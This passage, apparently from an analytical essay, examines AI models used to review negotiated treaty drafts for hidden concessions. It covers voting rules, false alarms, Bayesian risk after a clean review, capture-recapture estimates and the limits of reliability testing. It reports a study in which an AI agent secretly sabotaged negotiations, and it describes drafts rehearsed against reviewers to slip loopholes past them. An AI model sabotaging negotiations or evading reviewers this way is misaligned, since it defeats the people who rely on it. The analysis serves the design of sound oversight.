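| Objections needed to stop the signature | Concessions missed, unrelated misses | Concessions missed, same hard cases | Sound drafts stopped |
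| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One (veto) | 0.6% | 7.4% | 14.3% |
| Two (majority) | 8.6% | 12.2% | 0.7% |
| Three | 44.9% | 34.4% | 0.01% |

In *Pramāṇa*, Kadaboina (2026) compared these rules on computer code. Three models from different companies (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B) judged 100 correct programs and 100 programs with a planted bug. The veto caught all 100 bugs but stopped 79 of the correct programs. The majority rule caught 98 bugs and stopped 47 correct programs, and requiring all three objections caught 83 and stopped 25. Compared with the majority rule, the veto caught two more bugs and raised 32 more false alarms. But these bugs were easy to catch. Haiku alone caught 98, so the veto could add at most two. It should add more where single reviewers miss a lot, as they probably do with hidden concessions. The pilot is also small, and Kadaboina chose the reviewers'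 instructions using some of the same problems.

Whether the extra false alarms are worth it depends on what happens after an objection. Take a principal that subtracts 0.5 for each system with suffering minds. In the worst case, the honest treaty is worth 400 to it, no treaty is worth 250, and the treaty with the loophole is worth 100. Suppose 20% of drafts hide a concession and the reviewers find the same cases hard. Compared with the majority rule, the veto catches a hidden concession in about 1% more of all drafts and wrongly stops about 11% more.

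If an objection ends the talks, each concession caught saves 150 and each false alarm costs 150, so the veto does more harm than good. If an objection only sends the clause back for correction, catching a concession gains 300 minus the cost of the delay, and a false alarm costs only the delay. The veto is then the better rule if a delay costs less than about 25 units. A principal that adopts a veto should let it stop the signature without ending the negotiation.

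People may have to make some deals early, and delay can greatly reduce what those deals achieve. In Forethought's example of two great powers, the gain from sharing power is what remains after each side receives as much as its gamble is worth to it. At even odds, this is 98% of all resources. It falls to 60% when one side has a 90% chance of winning and to 9% when it has a 99% chance. A false alarm that delays the signature while one side pulls ahead could therefore eliminate much of the gain.

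### Who gains from a blocked deal

A reviewer's veto gives power to anyone who can trigger an objection. A counterparty that expects to grow stronger may prefer to sign later, or not at all, without appearing to refuse. It could test clauses on public reviewers until it finds a harmless one that sets off a false alarm, then put that clause in an otherwise good draft. The principal would then appear to be holding up the treaty. After enough false alarms, the principal might also start ignoring its reviewers, and the counterparty could then submit a draft with a real concession.

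A rival inside the principal's community could do the same. Suppose one faction wants to keep all 500 star systems and does not care about the ban. If any one reviewer can veto the treaty, the faction needs to influence only one, perhaps by writing its instructions. The faction could also add a demand to the brief that no treaty can meet. If each of five reviewers has an independent 5% chance of being under a rival's control, there is a 23% chance that at least one is, but only a 0.1% chance that at least three are, enough to block a deal by majority. However, a majority rule makes it easier to push a bad treaty through, because a rival has to silence only three reviewers instead of all five.

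The closest evidence on abuse of blocking power comes from *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026). Five AI agents negotiated a series of 20 projects, and each deal needed four of the five votes. One agent secretly wanted every negotiation to fail. In every negotiation, at least seven deals met all the minimum demands of the four honest agents, who could pass any of them without the saboteur. After each negotiation, the agents rated how much they trusted one another and carried the ratings into the next.

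The honest agents soon identified the saboteur. By the fifth game in the main setting, they gave it the lowest trust score in 82.5% to 100% of assessments, depending on the model and the scoring method. But agents that received their scores without advice on using them still failed to agree in 47% to 64.5% of games, which was not significantly better than agents without scores.

Many games failed because an honest agent held out for better terms and voted no alongside the saboteur. In the main setting, this happened in about 90% of the failed games played by Gemini 2.5 Flash with trust scores, and in up to 48% of those played by Grok 4.1 Fast. The honest holdout had usually identified the saboteur, but it realised in only 0.8% of cases that the saboteur's rejection made its own vote decisive.

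Sarker and colleagues then gave Grok agents the same trust scores with instructions on how to use them. Agreement rose by 16.5 to 30.5 percentage points in games with one hard bargainer. In games with two, the gains were smaller and could be due to chance. Gemini agents did not clearly benefit from the instructions. Instructions with random or identical scores did not reliably help either, so Grok's gains depended on real information about the saboteur.

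These agents were negotiators rather than reviewers, and the saboteur did not change its methods when the others distrusted it. Still, under the four-vote rule the honest agents could pass a deal without its vote, whereas a veto would have let it block every deal. The results suggest that a principal should decide in advance how to handle an unreliable objector, because recognising one may not be enough. The principal could let any reviewer suspend the signature, and have a person whom no single faction has chosen rule on the objection by a fixed date.

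### What it means when nobody objects

Suppose the principal uses two reviewers with a veto, and neither objects. The chance that the draft still hides a concession follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence:

chance after a clean review = *pm* / (*pm* + (1 − *p*)*s*)

Here *p* is the chance of a concession before the review, *m* is the chance that both reviewers miss it, and *s* is the chance that a sound draft draws no objection. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 5% of sound drafts, and these errors are unrelated, *s* is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%.

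If *p* is 20% and the joint miss rate is 9%, 200 of 1,000 drafts hide a concession, and 18 of those pass review. Of the 800 sound drafts, 722 pass. A draft that passes therefore has an 18 in 740 chance, or 2.4%, of hiding a concession. The table shows how this chance changes with other miss rates and with a less trustworthy counterparty.

| Situation | Both reviewers miss | Chance after a clean review, if 20% before | Chance after a clean review, if 50% before |
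| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misses are unrelated | 3.2% | 0.9% | 3.5% |
| Same hard cases | 9% | 2.4% | 9.1% |
| Draft rehearsed on one reviewer, other misses half | 50% | 12% | 36% |
| Draft rehearsed on both reviewers | 100% | 22% | 53% |

The chance of a concession after a clean review can thus be 1% or 12%, depending on what the counterparty did beforehand. In the last row, the clean review slightly raises that chance, because a rehearsed draft always passes while a sound one sometimes fails. If honest counterparties also rehearse to avoid false alarms, a clean review doesn't change the chance at all.

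Whether 12% is too high depends on how much the principal needs the deal. With a weight of 0.5 per suffering system, signing is better than having no treaty unless the chance of the loophole is above 50%. With a weight of 0.22, the honest treaty is worth 400, no treaty is worth 390 and the treaty with the loophole is worth 268. With that weight, the principal should sign only if the chance is below 7.6%, so it should sign at 2.4% and refuse at 12%. If waiting could bring a better reviewer or draft, the principal should also compare signing now with signing later.

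The 5% false-alarm rate is optimistic for a long treaty. A reviewer that wrongly flags just 1% of clauses will flag something in 87% of sound treaties with 200 clauses, assuming its errors are unrelated. So a "clean" review will often mean that somebody considered the reviewer's objections and dismissed them all. If that person wrongly dismisses one genuine concession in ten, the 2.4% roughly doubles.

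### Hiding concessions on purpose

The miss rates in these calculations are invented, but a principal can measure its own panel's miss rate with practice drafts. Suppose the panel catches all of 300 planted concessions. If its true miss rate were 1%, it would have had a 4.9% chance of doing so (0.99 to the power of 300), so the principal can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most about 1%. The *rule of three* approximates this limit by dividing 3 by the number of trials. With a joint miss rate of 1%, a clean review would lower a 20% chance of a concession to about 0.3%.

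The 300 trials have to be independent of one another. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a test of AI code review with planted defects, recorded no errors on one measure, and the rule of three put the upper limit at about 2.1%. But the trials were repeated runs on a handful of cases, so the paper does not present that figure as a limit on the real error rate. When it corrected its other comparisons for this grouping, none remained statistically significant. Similarly, 300 practice drafts made from 30 concessions, each reworded ten times, may provide little more information than 30 trials, and a panel that catches 30 out of 30 could still have a miss rate of almost 10%.

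The result also applies only to concessions like the planted ones. If the person planting them never thinks of minds that cannot report suffering, a perfect score is no evidence that the reviewers would catch a loophole involving such minds. Disguising the planted concessions makes the test somewhat more realistic. Kadaboina added misleading comments, reassuring checks and other distractions to 30 buggy programs. A panel of three Claude models caught 98% of the bugs without the distractions and between 93% and 97% with them. But a script added the distractions, and it did not adapt to what the panel caught.

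### Estimating what nobody found

Another method estimates the number of missed concessions from the real draft. Biologists who want to know how many fish live in a lake catch some, mark them, release them and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. This is *capture-recapture*. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 concessions, another finds 10, and they have 8 in common. The second reviewer found two-thirds of the first one's concessions. If it also found two-thirds of all the others, its 10 findings are two-thirds of the total, so the draft contains about 15:

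estimated total = 12 × 10 / 8 = 15

Together the reviewers have found 14, which suggests that one is left.

The method assumes that the second reviewer is no more likely to find the concessions the first reviewer found than the ones it missed. Shared blind spots break this assumption. Suppose the draft also contains ten concessions that neither reviewer could find. The counts would still be 12, 10 and 8, and the estimate would still be 15, although the true number would be at least 24.

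The hard-and-easy figures give a less extreme example. Out of 100 concessions, two reviewers each find 82 and have 73 in common. Capture-recapture gives an estimated total of 92. The reviewers have found 91 between them, so the principal would expect them to have missed one concession when they have missed nine.

Song's experiment can be used to check the estimate because the number of planted errors was known to be 150. Opus found 56 and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common. An estimate based on that overlap would give a total of about 102 errors, with about 17 missed by both models, when they actually both missed 65.

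Small counts cause a different problem. *Context Engineering* (2026), a guide to working with AI systems, uses a corrected formula that still gives an estimate when two reviewers find no defects in common. In its example, one reviewer found nothing, the other found 12 defects, and the formula gave a total of 12. That total doesn't show that the second reviewer found everything, because a reviewer that finds nothing provides no information about what the other one missed.

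Reviewers who find different cases hard should give better estimates, which is a reason to compare an AI reviewer with a person. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compared nine sets of decisions, made by people and by language models, about which publications belonged in a research review. Of the 316 publications that belonged, seven appeared in only one set, and all seven were in sets chosen by people. But the researchers could confirm that a publication belonged only if one of the original screening processes had put it forward, so they could not count those that every process had missed.

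*An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026) offers a more cautious estimate of the chance that the next software bug a user encounters will be an undiscovered one. It divides the number of bugs that users have met exactly once by the total number of encounters. In simulations, the average estimate was never below the true chance. With 25 encounters, the estimate averaged 29% and the true figure 28%. A principal could run many reviews and use the same idea to judge whether another review of the same kind is likely to find anything new. But if every reviewer has the same blind spot and misses the concession, the estimate will still fall towards zero.

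### Why testing cannot rule out rare misses

Engineers of aircraft software have faced a harder version of this problem for decades. They often have to keep catastrophic failures below one per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* how much testing it would take to show that a program is this reliable.

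They start with someone who knows nothing about the program except that it has run for a time *t*₀ without failing. The chance that it will run for a further time *t* without failing is then

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

When *t* equals *t*₀, this probability is one half. A system therefore needs a billion hours of testing without failure, or more than 100,000 years, to have an even chance of running another billion hours without failure. Someone who starts out confident can end up confident after less testing, but most of that confidence did not come from the test. Likewise, a panel that has caught 300 planted concessions in a row has only about an even chance of catching all of the next 300.

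A good track record does not help much more. If a method has succeeded in all *n* of its uses, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of success next time at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), again assuming no prior knowledge of the method. After 20 successful treaty reviews, this is about 95%. Even that is too high for reviewers, because a treaty with an undiscovered loophole would count as a success.

*The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) shows that testing cannot establish independence at such low failure rates either. Suppose two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were unrelated, they would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually fail together once in ten million hours, a thousand times as often, a 100-year test would still most likely show no joint failure, and the engineers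 might wrongly conclude that the programs were independent.

The same thing can happen with reviewers. If two reviewers each miss 1% of concessions, the product rule gives a joint miss rate of 0.01%. If the true joint rate is 0.1%, ten times as high, they will still get through 300 planted concessions without a joint miss 74% of the time. The principal should use the 1% limit that the test of the whole panel supports, not a smaller figure from multiplying the reviewers' individual miss rates.

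A treaty signed once is in some ways an easier case than an aircraft. Only one draft has to be right, so the principal can accept a failure rate far higher than one in a billion. AI reviewers can also read thousands of practice drafts in parallel, so testing does not have to take centuries. The hard part is writing thousands of realistic concessions. If the counterparty has not rehearsed, a panel that passes a large and varied test could be good enough to rely on.

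But a single treaty lacks some protections that aircraft have. An airline that finds a fault in one aircraft can fix the others, while a community that has signed away 100 star systems may have nothing left to repair. If 1,000 communities rely on the same panel, a 0.3% chance of a hidden concession in each treaty means an average of three bad treaties.

Littlewood and Strigini point out that test results predict later performance only if the test cases resemble those in real use. Unlike the conditions an aircraft's software faces, a contract draft can be written by an opponent who has learned what the reviewers miss. Testing the reviewers with planted concessions can't set an upper limit on that risk, however many are planted, unless the people planting them have worked as hard as a counterparty would to find those weaknesses.

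Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the surrounding system so that nobody has to rely on near-perfect software. Under British nuclear guidelines, for example, engineers were never to assume that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, which is a reason to add separate, redundant safety mechanisms. A treaty could similarly give inspectors their own definition of suffering, so that one bad definition does not defeat the whole ban.

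The parties could also commit to less at a time. Forethought considers a first agreement that covers only the resources likely to be useful within about 20 years, with a promise to negotiate again before it ends. The 1959 Antarctic Treaty allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories did not know how valuable Antarctica would be. But whichever side has become stronger by the time they renegotiate can demand better terms, and both sides may race to become stronger.

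### Who checks the reviewers

Measuring a reviewer requires knowing which drafts contain concessions. Kadaboina describes the regress this creates. Existing tests supply only some of the correct answers needed to measure a judge. Getting better answers means either solving the judge's problem or using a stronger judge, which someone then has to check.

Kadaboina's own pilot ran into this difficulty. Three Claude models, voting by majority, stopped 5% of the supposedly correct programs in one collection and 42% in the other. Some programs in the second collection had real faults that its tests missed, so some of the apparent false alarms were correct. Kadaboina alone decided which alarms were justified, and acknowledges that this limits the result.

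Kadaboina lists three partial solutions: bringing in correct answers from elsewhere, adjusting how confident the judge is, and removing the language model from the checking step. The first two still need examples with known answers. Kadaboina therefore proposes that AI agents attach to each claim a record of its source and how to check it, so that an ordinary program can repeat the simpler checks. Such a program could confirm that a reviewer quoted a clause correctly, but Kadaboina does not claim that these records settle questions of judgement.

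A principal can still reasonably stop the regress of reviewers checking reviewers at some points. If someone plants a concession to test a reviewer, that person already knows it is there, so no further judge is needed to confirm it. If two systems disagree about how three clauses fit together, a person can read the clauses and decide. Neither method depends on a stronger AI system, but the person may decide wrongly and can settle only disputes that somebody has raised.

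The principal can also stop adding reviewers when the expense, delay and false alarms from the next one would outweigh the loss it is expected to prevent. Under the hard-and-easy figures, with a 20% chance of a concession and a loss of 300 units if it gets through, a second reviewer saves the principal 5.4 units on average, and a third saves about 1 more. This calculation relies on measured or guessed miss rates, so it helps the principal decide where to end the regress but doesn't prove that the last reviewer is reliable.

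### A verdict from a later model

Forethought's proposal to void a deal if an agreed future model judges it ill-conceived would postpone part of the review until after the signature. Because nobody has built that model yet, a counterparty cannot rehearse on it, as it might with any reviewer available today. The later model may also know much more. After 20 years of experience with artificial minds, the gap in a definition based on self-reports could be obvious.

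A later model may have fewer blind spots, but those it has may be the same as today's reviewers'. Developers may train it on the outputs of today's models, and in the 2025 studies the errors of more accurate models were more alike. If the later model misses half of the concessions that got past the original reviewers, a 12% chance that a bad treaty stays in force usefully falls to about 6%. But the half is an invented figure, and nobody can measure the real one in advance. The principal can test today's reviewers on planted concessions before it signs, but it has to agree to the later model without testing it.

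The model would also need a standard. Courts can already release people from contracts on grounds such as duress or mistake, but only in fairly extreme cases, and not for poor judgement alone. Forethought wants broader grounds but admits that it is hard to tell a bad decision from a sensible gamble that went badly. This difficulty matters most for deals that depend on uncertainty. Once one great power has won the race, it would benefit from having the power-sharing agreement declared a mistake. The model therefore has to judge the deal by what the parties could have known when they signed. They could seal the draft, both briefs and the reviewers' reports at the signing and have the model judge from those, although its training data would probably still include how things turned out.

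For bets on moral questions, Forethought suggests that the parties agree in advance on a developer they both trust, the date, the exact wording of the question, and tests of the model's fairness and rigour. Those precautions would suit a voiding clause too. The clause should also limit the number of reviews, since it is a veto that someone can use years later. If each model has a 5% chance of wrongly voiding a good treaty, and the losing side can ask ten models, the treaty has about a 40% chance of being voided, assuming the models' errors are unrelated.

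Voiding the star-systems treaty would not fully repair the damage. If both sides return to an even split with no ban, a principal with a weight of 0.5 is still 150 units worse off in the worst case than under an honest treaty. Voiding the treaty also would not undo any suffering that had already happened. Letting the later model correct only the definition would be better, but the counterparty might not agree to let an unknown system rewrite its obligations.

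A voiding clause also has to be enforceable against whichever party is stronger by then. The counterparty would hold 600 systems and might control the company that trains the agreed model. If AI systems enforce the treaty, their designers have to build them from the start to accept the later verdict. The counterparty could also hide a concession in the voiding clause, such as the right to choose the model, so reviewers need to examine that clause as carefully as the definition of suffering.
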